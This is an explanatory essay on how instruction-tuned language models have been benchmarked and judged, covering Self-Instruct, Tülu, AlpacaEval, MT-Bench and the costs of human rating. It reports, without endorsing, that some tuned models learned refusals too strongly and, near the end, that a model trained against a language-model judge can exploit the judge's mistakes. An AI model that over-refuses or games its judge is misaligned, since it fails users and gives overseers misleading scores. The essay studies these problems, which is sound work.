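| Tuned on Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |
| Tuned on Self-Instruct | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| InstructGPT, version 001 | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |
| InstructGPT, version 002 | – | 168 | 208 |
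| InstructGPT, version 003 | – | 192 | 222 |

The researchers left the two newer InstructGPT versions out of the benchmark test because OpenAI had probably trained them on its tasks.

The model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions beat the Self-Instruct model by 9.6 points on the benchmark but got 38 fewer A grades on everyday requests. The model tuned on both datasets had the highest benchmark score but got 29 fewer A grades than the model tuned on Self-Instruct alone. In this experiment, adding the benchmark's training data raised the benchmark score and made the answers to everyday requests worse.

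The four models that had not trained on the benchmark's tasks still ranked in the same order on both tests, with InstructGPT first, followed by the Self-Instruct model, the T0 version and plain GPT-3. Only the two models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions changed places with the others. This suggests that the benchmark was a reasonable guide to how well a model handled everyday requests unless the model had trained on the benchmark's format, although six models are too few to be sure.

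The benchmark was also a poor guide to how much data to generate. Its score stopped improving after a few hundred instructions, while most of the improvement on everyday requests came from the first 16,000. After tuning on the 175 seed tasks alone, GPT-3 earned an A on 31% of these requests, slightly more than the 29% it achieved with 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. With all the generated data it reached 44%. When the researchers had the newest InstructGPT rewrite all the answers in the training data, the share of A grades rose to 54%.

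### How fair was the second test?

Each test favoured training data from the same source. The people who wrote the seed tasks belonged to the same laboratory as those who wrote and graded the 252 requests. Wang, Kordi and colleagues compared each seed instruction with the most similar test instruction and found an average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.34 for the everyday requests and 0.21 for the benchmark. The closer resemblance to the everyday requests may partly explain why 175 seed tasks did so well.

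InstructGPT is a better comparison, since OpenAI had trained it without Self-Instruct's seed tasks. The model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 8.7 points higher than InstructGPT on the benchmark, but gave only 104 acceptable answers to everyday requests, compared with InstructGPT's 173. The choice of seed tasks cannot explain that reversal. The reversal also fits an earlier finding, using different judges and requests, that OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT to models tuned on FLAN's and T0's data.

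Longer training answers do not obviously explain the result either. The answers GPT-3 generated averaged 19 words, shorter than the average answer in Super-NaturalInstructions. The kinds of request in the training data may have mattered more.

The published grades come from one of the two raters. The other rater's grades followed the same trends, and the two agreed well on which answers were acceptable (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But they had set common standards beforehand, so outside raters might not have agreed with them as well.

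The requests were also a guess at what users wanted. Several involved software, including one for a "user story" about Gmail and one for a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. People outside a computer science department might have written a different list.

### Unnatural Instructions and the older tests

In the same month, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) also generated training data with a language model, in *Unnatural Instructions*, but did not add a test of everyday requests. They began with 15 examples from the Super-NaturalInstructions training set, showed an InstructGPT model three at a time, and had it write a fourth. This produced 68,478 examples, of which they used 64,000 for training. They then had a language model rephrase the instructions, which brought the total to 240,670.

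The researchers tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on the generated examples and compared it with the same model tuned on 64,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. They tested both models on the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark, six of T0's held-out datasets, BIG-Bench Hard, and LMentry, a set of elementary language exercises that a program checks. All scores below are zero-shot, and those for BIG-Bench Hard use the tasks' original format.

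| Training data | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0's datasets | BIG-Bench Hard | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| Generated examples | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| Generated examples with rephrasings | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

Training on the human-written data gave better results on its own benchmark and worse results on the other three. Rephrasing the instructions increased this difference. Honovich and colleagues suggest that the first generated examples had copied the format of Super-NaturalInstructions, which helped on that benchmark and hurt elsewhere. When they rewrote BIG-Bench Hard as question answering with added instructions, all three models scored between 29 and 30. Automatic tests in several different formats could therefore reveal that a model had overfitted to one of them.

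They could not show whether people would like the answers. Honovich and colleagues checked 200 generated training examples by hand and found 56.5% of them correct, but nobody rated the trained model's answers to users' requests. The researchers write that OpenAI's prompts reflected "a different (and arguably more desirable) distribution" of instructions, but that collecting such data required a live product with users and a lot of paid annotation.

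That is a good reason to generate training data but a weaker reason to leave everyday requests out of the evaluation, because the Self-Instruct team had tested models on such requests without a product or a paid workforce. Two researchers still each had to grade about 2,000 answers for the main comparison alone. An automatic benchmark required no human grading and let Honovich and colleagues compare many ways of generating the data. They trained models on small samples from each version of their method and chose between the versions by ROUGE-L on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks.

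### Where the two test sets are now

The 252 requests became part of a larger test that replaced most of the human grading with language models. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) combined them with requests from four other sources to make a set of 805. A group of simulated judges compares each model's answers to these requests with those of an InstructGPT model. Self-Instruct supplied almost a third of the set, more than any other source. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by win rate, consists of the same 805 requests.

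Cost was one reason for the change. Human judges cost $242 for each model tested on the 805 requests, while the simulated judges were 25 times cheaper. The simulated judges agreed with the majority of three human judges 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

The AlpacaFarm researchers also compared their set with 200 requests that people had typed into a public demo of Alpaca. Across 11 systems, win rates on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (r² = 0.97). This is evidence that the combined set resembles simple everyday use. The Self-Instruct team had not been able to check this for the 252 requests alone.

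Researchers still use the Super-NaturalInstructions test set. *REFINE-AF* repeated both Self-Instruct tests in 2025 with newer open models. On Super-NaturalInstructions, its method beat ordinary Self-Instruct by less than 0.2 points with the full training data, and every average was below the 6.8 that untuned GPT-3 had scored in 2022. For the 252 requests, the researchers graded the answers themselves and found more of them satisfactory. In 2026, *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* used the Super-NaturalInstructions collection instead to study how tasks interfere with one another when a model trains on them together.

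The test set is especially common in work on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) compares training methods by ROUGE-L on five sets of instructions, including Super-NaturalInstructions, Unnatural Instructions and the 252 requests. Wang, Kordi and colleagues had graded responses to those requests by hand because automatic scores could not measure the quality of many of them.

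*DistillLens* (2026) defends ROUGE-L by citing its agreement with human judgement in the original Super-NaturalInstructions study, but that study covered only the benchmark's own tasks. *DWA-KD* (2026) describes the 252 requests as "user-oriented". It uses only the 1,694 benchmark items, out of about 9,000, that have longer reference answers. This selection brings the benchmark closer to everyday writing, but Doostmohammadi and colleagues had found ROUGE-L much less reliable on tasks with long answers.

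Na, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, used ROUGE-L on the same five sets but added other measures because ROUGE-L mainly captures shared wording. They had GPT-4 grade small GPT-2 models' answers to the 252 requests. Their own method came first by both measures, but the three rivals finished in opposite orders. The rival with the highest ROUGE-L score, 14.2, got the lowest grade from GPT-4, and the one with the lowest score, 12.6, got the highest grade. The gaps were small, and GPT-4 is not a perfect judge either. Na and colleagues also used ROUGE-L for OpenLLaMA2 models, but for Qwen2.5 models they reported win rates on AlpacaEval and two other sets of requests.

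## Tülu: academic and chat training data compared on one base model

In 2023, several of the researchers behind Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct ran a much wider comparison of training data. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned Meta's LLaMA models on each of twelve public datasets and then on mixtures of them. They named the models trained on their final mixture Tülu, after a cross between two camel species.

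Developers were advertising some open chatbots as comparable to ChatGPT. The Tülu researchers objected that most of the evidence for this covered only a few tasks and relied on another language model's judgement. They tested their own models on benchmarks and open-ended requests.

### One model, twelve datasets

Three of the twelve datasets came from existing language-processing tasks: Super-NaturalInstructions, Flan 2022, and the part of Flan 2022 with written-out reasoning. People wrote two more, Dolly and Open Assistant, from scratch. OpenAI's models generated the answers in another six, including Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca. The last was ShareGPT, which pairs real users' requests with chatbots' replies. The researchers converted everything to the same chat format, used only 100,000 of Flan 2022's examples, and trained a fresh copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA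 on each dataset.

They measured how helpful the models were on open-ended requests using the 805 requests in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from version 003 of InstructGPT and picks the better one. The table shows seven of the twelve datasets, and its maths column gives the percentage of school word problems solved.

| Training data | Average answer (tokens) | MMLU | Maths | AlpacaEval win rate |
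|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
| Flan 2022 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9% |
| Alpaca's requests, GPT-4's answers | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |

The Flan model beat the ShareGPT model by 1.3 points on MMLU but trailed it by 67 points on AlpacaEval. Someone choosing training data by MMLU alone would have picked Flan and ended up with a model whose answers GPT-4 liked less than a competing model's on almost every open-ended request.

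The Flan model's 3.2% win rate means that its answers nearly always lost to those of a strong opponent, but it doesn't show how much worse they were. The researchers did not run AlpacaEval on the untuned LLaMA, which could barely follow instructions, so it is also unclear whether tuning on Flan data improved its answers to these requests. The test separates weak models poorly. Human graders had clearly preferred a GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct to one tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, but LLaMA models tuned on the same two datasets had win rates of 5.0% and 4.2%. The base model and the judge were different too, but an opponent this strong left little room for a difference to appear.

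### Was it the length of the answers?

Two of the datasets come close to a controlled experiment. Both contain the same 52,002 requests from Alpaca, but in one, GPT-4 wrote the answers instead of an InstructGPT model. With GPT-4's answers, the average length increased from 65 to 162 tokens and the win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%, while MMLU rose by only two points. The choice of requests can't explain this gain. Length alone may not explain it, because GPT-4's answers were probably better as well as longer, and GPT-4 was the judge.

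Of the twelve datasets, the three with average answers above 100 tokens produced models with win rates of 58% or more. The other nine produced win rates below 22%, and among them answer length predicted win rate poorly. Dolly's answers averaged 91 tokens and its model won 13.7% of comparisons, while Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, averaged 53 tokens and its model won 21.9%.

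Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested several of the same tuned models in *FLASK*, separating long answers from short ones. Their test has 1,740 items from 122 datasets. For each item, GPT-4 picks the three most relevant of 12 skills, such as factuality or completeness, and rates the answer on each from 1 to 5 using a reference answer. On most skills, the Flan model did worse than models trained on ShareGPT, Alpaca and two other datasets. On items with reference answers of fewer than five words, it did about as well as the others. Ye, Kim and colleagues concluded that the model had the underlying ability but failed to write long answers.

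This is good evidence for answer length as a mechanism. But Flan 2022 is full of questions with very short answers, so the model may have done better on such questions because they were familiar. Training again on longer versions of Flan's answers would separate the two explanations, an experiment Ye, Kim and colleagues left to future work.

They also compared average answer length with each skill's score across 12 models. Length correlated with completeness (0.74) and insightfulness (0.76), but only weakly with logical correctness (0.15).

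The writing test in INSTRUCTEVAL fits this pattern. Flan-T5 trailed Flan-Alpaca by three times as much on relevance, which rewarded depth, as on coherence. In argumentative writing, Flan-T5's answers lacked depth but were orderly, and its coherence score was slightly higher than Flan-Alpaca's (3.40 against 3.28). Flan-T5 did worst in creative writing, where it scored 2.50 for relevance against Flan-Alpaca's 3.70.

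Answer length does not explain every difference between academic datasets. Flan 2022 and Super-NaturalInstructions both have short answers, but models trained on them differed when Chia and colleagues asked them to pick the more helpful of two replies. Flan-T5, trained on Flan 2022, was right 75.3% of the time, while Tk-Instruct, trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, scored 54.8%, the same as untuned T5. The test required no writing, so a tendency to answer briefly should not have affected the scores.

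Training on short answers could also lower benchmark scores. BIG-Bench Hard prompts can either ask for the answer directly or show the reasoning first. The untuned seven-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 32.2 on the direct version and 33.0 on the version with reasoning. After tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored 37.4 and 3.3. The 13-billion-parameter model tuned on the same data scored only 9.4 and 4.5. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that training on data without written-out reasoning makes a model lose the ability to produce it. By 2023 many of the harder benchmarks depended on such reasoning, so brief training answers had become a handicap even for researchers who cared only about accuracy.

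### The case against preference scores

The Tülu researchers did not conclude that AlpacaEval was the better test. Across their 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a model's answers. They also wrote a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more distinct tokens. Its win rates explained about 91% of the variation in the win rates from GPT-4's judgments.

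This result casts doubt on the test as a measure of helpfulness, but less than it first seems to. Repeating a sentence adds almost no distinct tokens, so an answer with many of them usually contains more material. If one model offers five pieces of advice and another offers one, a fair judge would often agree with a dummy judge that only counts distinct tokens.

Comparisons between particular models are more troubling. The 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model won 70.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while the 65-billion-parameter Tülu won 61.8%. Yet Tülu scored much higher on all the researchers' other tests of ability: 59.2 to 49.3 on MMLU, 59.0 to 27.0 in maths, and 49.4 to 34.1 in programming. Enlarging the ShareGPT model from 13 to 30 billion parameters raised its maths score from 27.0 to 47.5 but left its win rate at about 70%. Many of AlpacaEval's 805 requests probably don't need the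 abilities that the larger models had gained, so GPT-4's ratings may not have reflected them.

### The case against benchmarks

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made the opposite complaint the same year in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They argued that benchmarks such as MMLU could not distinguish a chat model from its base model, although users strongly preferred the chat model. They attributed this to the benchmarks' narrow set of tasks and introduced two tests of their own.

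MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. For example, a model might have to write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put the same request to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. Visitors choose their own requests, so researchers don't have to guess what users want, a problem that had limited the Self-Instruct test.

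LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored 47.0 on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench. After tuning on Alpaca's data, it scored 48.1 and 4.53. The MMLU score barely reflected a change that any user would have noticed.

However, one comparison in the same results supports the Tülu researchers. Zheng and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter version of their chat model, Vicuna, on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on the full ShareGPT collection, which had 77 times as many tokens. The two versions scored almost the same on MT-Bench (5.95 and 6.00), but the one trained on the full collection did much better on MMLU (47.1 versus 37.3). A few thousand good conversations were enough to teach the style that raised GPT-4's MT-Bench ratings, and the extra knowledge from the rest of the data hardly affected them.

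GPT-4's reliability as a judge matters to both sides. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). Zheng and colleagues also tested whether padding affected its judgments by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list on top. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. This makes it less likely that GPT-4's preference for answers with more distinct tokens was just a preference for padding.

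GPT-4 was a worse judge of whether an answer was right. In 20 trials on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, including some to problems it could solve when asked directly. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to three, but open-ended tests were meant to work without reference answers.

The paper's opening example has a similar flaw, which its text does not mention. When asked what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, both LLaMA and Vicuna correctly answer that the money supply increases. When asked for three effects on daily life, LLaMA repeats three times that the money supply will grow, while Vicuna discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4's assessment describes Vicuna's answer as relevant and accurate. But the answer includes the claim that the purchases may make mortgages and car loans more expensive, and buying bonds normally lowers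 interest rates. Vicuna's answer is still much more useful than LLaMA's, though a reader who acted on it could lose money.

Zheng and colleagues recommended using both kinds of test, as did Wang, Ivison and colleagues. The two groups started from opposite complaints, and each found that a single score could miss a large difference between models.

### Answers that people found acceptable

In the Tülu study's human evaluation, eighteen researchers and students judged answers to 332 requests, the 252 from Self-Instruct and 80 from the Vicuna project. They decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it answered the request without significant errors or repetition, and then said which of two answers was more helpful. When two people judged the same items, they agreed 84% of the time on acceptability and 72% of the time on preference, with partial credit when only one of them called a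 tie.

People broadly agreed with the automatic tests. They preferred the 65-billion-parameter Tülu to the seven-billion-parameter one, and preferred ChatGPT to the larger Tülu.

Raters may rank models differently when asked which answer they prefer than when asked whether an answer is good enough, which they can judge without a rival model. GPT-4 gave the small Tülu a higher AlpacaEval win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned only on human-written data (43.4%), but human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. The larger model was also far better on benchmarks, scoring 60.0 in maths against the small Tülu's 25.0. Its answers seem to have been plainer and more often correct.

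The human raters saw answers from only four models, none of them trained on Flan data alone, so the Flan model's 3.2% win rate comes entirely from GPT-4's judgements. That result agrees with OpenAI's 2022 human comparison, in which labelers preferred a model trained on written demonstrations to GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data.

### Mixing academic data with chats

The researchers tried two mixtures. The first combined the best human-written sources: Flan 2022, its reasoning data, Dolly and Open Assistant. The second, which produced Tülu, added ShareGPT, the Alpaca requests with GPT-4's answers, and a set of programming requests. They joined the datasets without adjusting the proportions. The scores below are for models with 13 billion parameters, and the last column averages the other six.

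| Training data | Maths | Programming | Questions in 11 languages | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 49.3 | 40.4 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human-written mixture | 38.5 | 25.0 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Full mixture (Tülu) | 40.5 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

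Tülu had the best average, although it came first on only two of the six tests. It scored 13.5 points higher in maths and 15 points higher on questions in other languages than a model trained on ShareGPT alone, but its win rate was 14 points lower. Most of the maths gain probably came from the reasoning data, since a model trained on that part alone scored 40.0 in maths. That model won only 6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

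The benefit of mixing shrank as the models grew. At 65 billion parameters, Tülu averaged 56.7 and the ShareGPT model 56.3. The untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA already did about as well as Tülu on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual questions, so the academic data could add less. The ShareGPT model still did much worse on the multilingual test, scoring 31.6 against 56.8 for the untuned model, because its training data lacked other languages.

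The choice of data also affected safety, which neither MMLU nor AlpacaEval was designed to measure. Given prompts meant to provoke hateful text, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA produced toxic answers 83% of the time before tuning and 61% after tuning on Flan. The rate was 2.5% after tuning on ShareGPT and 0.1% after tuning on Tülu's mixture. ChatGPT itself had a rate of 28%, so the Tülu researchers suspect that their models had learned its refusals too strongly.

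A later experiment found less benefit in adding academic data. In *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models on every combination of P3, Alpaca and a programming dataset, using 20,000 examples from each. They tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and had GPT-4 rate them from 0 to 100 on eight of FLASK's skills.

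| Training data | Benchmarks, 7 billion | FLASK, 7 billion | Benchmarks, 13 billion | FLASK, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 58.2 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| P3 and Alpaca | 56.9 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Adding P3 to Alpaca left the benchmark average unchanged and lowered the FLASK score by two to three points. Tuning the larger model on P3 alone reduced its success rate on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 15.4% to 0.3% with one attempt per problem.

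These results are consistent with the Tülu study, since P3 lacks the written-out reasoning that helped Tülu and none of the six benchmarks requires long calculations. They suggest that academic data improved a mixture only when it taught the model something the chat data did not. Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that P3 tends to harm chatbots.

Answer length may not fully explain the P3 models' low ratings, because GPT-4 rated them below the Alpaca models even for conciseness, by 70.4 to 84.0 at the larger size. If brevity had been their only fault, they should have scored well on conciseness. Either a poor overall impression lowered all of GPT-4's ratings, or the answers contained unnecessary words despite being short.

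### Evaluation since 2023

Academic researchers now often report both kinds of score for the same model. For *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with one to eight billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can verify. One of the three training sets was Tülu-v2, which succeeded the 2023 mixture and still includes Flan 2022 data.

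They were studying which part of each example a model should learn from. Instruction tuning normally trains a model to predict only the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the request and the answer separate weights:

loss = −(λₚ × log-probability of the request + λᵣ × log-probability of the answer) / number of tokens counted

The log-probabilities are sums over the whole training set, and the usual method sets λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1. Those values did not give the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over models and datasets, the best weight for the request (λₚ) was 0.17 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.48 on IFEval. A researcher who used only one of these tests would have recommended a different way of training depending on which one it was.

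In this study, "generalization" means performance across these five benchmarks. In 2021, Wei and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for success on a kind of task that they had removed from training. The new average covers much more of what people want from an assistant but is harder to interpret, because it combines percentages of correct answers, a win rate against an InstructGPT model from 2022, and MT-Bench ratings multiplied by ten. Chatterjee and colleagues also used different judges, GPT-4o-mini for AlpacaEval and a Llama model for MT-Bench, so their figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023.

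Even a combination of tests can miss a serious weakness. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 ordinary questions, such as requests for explanations and advice, and added a trivial restriction, such as avoiding commas, bullet points or the word "the". The models obeyed most of these restrictions more than 90% of the time, but their answers became much less detailed. In one example, Llama 3.1's answer fell from 685 tokens to 297 when it had to avoid commas. Across seven instruction-tuned models, judges who saw both answers side by side rated the restricted ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive.

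Ten human evaluators also found losses in three of the models, of 17%, 27% and 47%. They marked the restricted answers down more for missing information than for style. By GPT-4o's count, the restricted answers kept only half of the factual claims in the originals. That figure probably overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also contain somewhat different facts.

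The models could still write full answers without commas. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let them answer freely first and then rewrite the answer under the restriction, the rewrites kept 59% to 96% of the original length, depending on the model. Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed no consistent loss from the restrictions. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's helpfulness depend on a few familiar layouts and phrases, so disturbing the layout changes how much the model plans to write. More realistic requirements, such as a corporate tone or cautious legal wording, also made answers less comprehensive.

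All the models in the study are well behind the leading models of late 2026. They had at most 70 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o-mini, whose size is not public. Size did not help within that range, and Llama lost more with 70 billion parameters than with eight billion.

A test that checks only whether a model obeyed would miss this problem, since a two-sentence answer without commas satisfies the instruction. A judge who rates one answer at a time, as in the usual form of MT-Bench, would also miss most of the damage. On one model, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a drop of 3.5% when a judge rated each answer alone and 23% when the same judge compared the two answers. The thin answers were acceptable on their own, and the judge could see what they lacked only by comparing them with the better ones.

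The difficulty of scoring open-ended answers now affects training as well as evaluation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers improve models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Creative writing and open questions have no such check, so developers use learned reward models, written scoring guides and language-model judges. Yang and colleagues warn that the resulting scores "remain proxies for the intended objective". A model trained against a language-model judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which makes its bias toward longer answers a bigger problem than it was when AlpacaEval only ranked finished models.

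## Why researchers kept the held-out-task goal, and what it changed

In 2021 and 2022, academic groups nearly always reported a score on held-out tasks as their main result, though two of the four main projects also had people judge some answers. By 2023, many groups reported both benchmark scores and preference ratings.

| Project | What counted as unseen | How researchers scored the answers | Did people judge any answers? |
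|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (September 2021) | A whole cluster of similar datasets | Mostly by ranking the permitted answers | No |
| T0 (October 2021) | Four tasks, plus some problems from BIG-bench | By ranking the permitted answers | No |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (April 2022) | 12 types of task, with no source dataset in common with the training tasks | ROUGE-L on written answers | Yes, a sample, beside the reference answers |
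| Flan 2022 (October 2022) | Benchmarks missing from the training data, which still contained similar questions | Mainly the share of correct answers | Yes in the first paper, on open-ended requests, but not in *The Flan Collection* |

The definition of an unseen task changed from one project to the next and had become much looser by Flan 2022. But in all four projects, the main result was still a score that a program could compute from public datasets with reference answers.

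The researchers also had open-ended tasks to hand, such as story composition in Super-NaturalInstructions, but mostly used them only for training.

### A question about transfer

The held-out-task goal let researchers test whether a model could do a kind of task it had never been trained on, given only a description of it. This test requires knowing which kinds of task were in the training data. A win rate on users' requests can't settle whether a model generalizes to new kinds of task, because a new OpenAI customer might ask for much the same kind of story as a customer whose requests were in the training data.

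OpenAI also kept that data private, so outsiders could not check. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale University, argued in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025) that anyone studying an AI system's abilities should pick a system whose training data they can inspect, and complained that most of the field does not.

Public data also let researchers examine the held-out-task test itself. Kung and Peng could strip down the definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, and the Tülu researchers could tune LLaMA on Flan 2022, because anyone could download both collections. Much of the evidence against the test comes from experiments like these. Researchers outside OpenAI could not examine the InstructGPT comparison in the same way.

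Even critics of benchmarks accepted part of this reasoning. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to presenting benchmarks such as GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, as measures of general ability. But they granted that checking whether knowledge learned on one task carries over to others tests "a specific and potentially well-defined kind of generalizability".

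Raji and colleagues objected to how the tasks were chosen. A test of general ability should take its tasks from some theory of that ability, but they found "samples of convenience" that teams had put together from whatever was easily available. The same criticism applies to all four projects. The rise in FLAN's scores after tuning is good evidence that learning carries over between tasks, but an average over datasets that earlier researchers happened to build is much weaker evidence of how general a model is.

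### GPT-3's scores and the reviewers

GPT-3 was the model to beat in 2021. Researchers could cite its published scores for free, but using the model cost money and carried a stigma. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that for a while people in the field frowned on studies mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that researchers had to pay for. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, recalled arguments over "API science", named after the interface customers used to access the model. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist, considered making another benchmark but stopped seeing the point because running it on GPT-3 would have been "product testing for free".

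Using GPT-3's published scores avoided most of this trouble. Sanh and colleagues could report that a public model matched or beat GPT-3 on most of their datasets while barely using OpenAI's service themselves. But tests without a GPT-3 score were usually left out of the main comparison, as FLAN's structured-data tasks were.

Such results also suited reviewers. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers, 69% of them academics. They report that a better benchmark score was the only result reviewers accepted without further justification. One interviewee described the immediate goal of a typical paper as "to get another 2%" and the bold entry in the results table. An industry researcher said that "most of the academic benchmarks out there are not real tasks".

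The habit of relying on benchmarks was about twenty years old. Senior interviewees remembered a small field in which everyone knew each other and judged new systems by watching demonstrations. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew too large for that. One interviewee also credited DARPA, the US defence research agency, which began to demand measurements every year. Some interviewees missed the riskier ideas that the agency had once funded. Others thought benchmarks had helped the field drop elegant methods that worked badly.

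Gururaja and colleagues did not study instruction tuning specifically, and they held their interviews between November 2022 and May 2023, when ChatGPT had just made older benchmarks look dated. But researchers had made similar complaints before ChatGPT. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argued that leaderboards had produced more accurate models while sacrificing fairness, efficiency and robustness, which matter to people who use the models. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) cites a 2019 warning that the success of quantitative benchmarks had helped bring about many poor ones.

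*Utility is in the Eye of the User* proposed that leaderboards publish more statistics, so that each user could rank the models by their own needs. These critics did not necessarily want conversation or advice to replace benchmarks, and a researcher could agree with them and still test a model on entailment.

### What reliable human ratings cost

Researchers who wanted to score open-ended answers in 2021 usually hired crowdworkers, and two studies from that year found serious problems with their ratings.

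In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 crowdworkers read stories, news articles and recipes and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Their agreement with one another was close to zero. Of the reasons given in 150 of the responses, 47% concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. Brief training raised accuracy to at most 55%.

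Guessing who wrote a text differs from judging whether it is helpful, but a rater who mostly notices spelling will probably also miss a false statement in a well-written answer.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowdworkers rate 200 short stories from 1 to 5 on three different days, with new workers each day. The same human-written stories averaged 3.71 for relevance on two of the days and 3.46 on the third. This difference is large enough that GPT-2's stories could look better than people's if the ratings were collected on the wrong day. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. English teachers rated the human stories above GPT-2's, but crowdworkers did so only when they saw the two side by side.

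Neither study recommended replacing human evaluation with automatic scores. Karpinska and colleagues call ROUGE and BLEU "mostly uninformative" for open-ended text and urge researchers to hire experts if they can. Clark and colleagues want less reliance on small batches of untrained raters and more tests of whether a text is useful in practice. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, some teams had already moved from crowdworkers to teachers or to raters they trained in person. The research therefore supported spending more on human evaluation, but a group with little money could easily take it as a reason to avoid human evaluation altogether.

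In *GENIE*, Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) built a public service for more careful human evaluation. It sent each submitted model's answers to crowdworkers for rating, along with hidden test questions to catch careless workers. In one translation evaluation, they removed five of the 88 workers. Removing even a few mattered because in earlier trials a few careless workers had sometimes supplied up to half of the ratings. Evaluating a model cost about $600 for 800 translated sentences, or $350 for 300 longer items.

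GENIE's ratings were broadly stable from day to day, unlike the story ratings. But Khashabi and colleagues tested this stability on answers to school science questions, which raters can judge by a much clearer standard than how enjoyable a story is. The result does not show that crowdworkers could have rated advice or fiction as consistently.

Daniel Khashabi and Noah Smith worked on both GENIE and Super-NaturalInstructions, so they knew the case for human ratings and also the price. At GENIE's rates, the 600 answers that people judged for each system in the Super-NaturalInstructions study would cost $450 to $700 per system. That is affordable for a handful of systems, but Wang also reports an experiment in which the researchers trained a model on each of ten prompt formats and tested it on all ten. Human ratings of 600 answers for each of the 100 combinations would have cost $45,000 to $70,000,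 while ROUGE-L scores were almost free.

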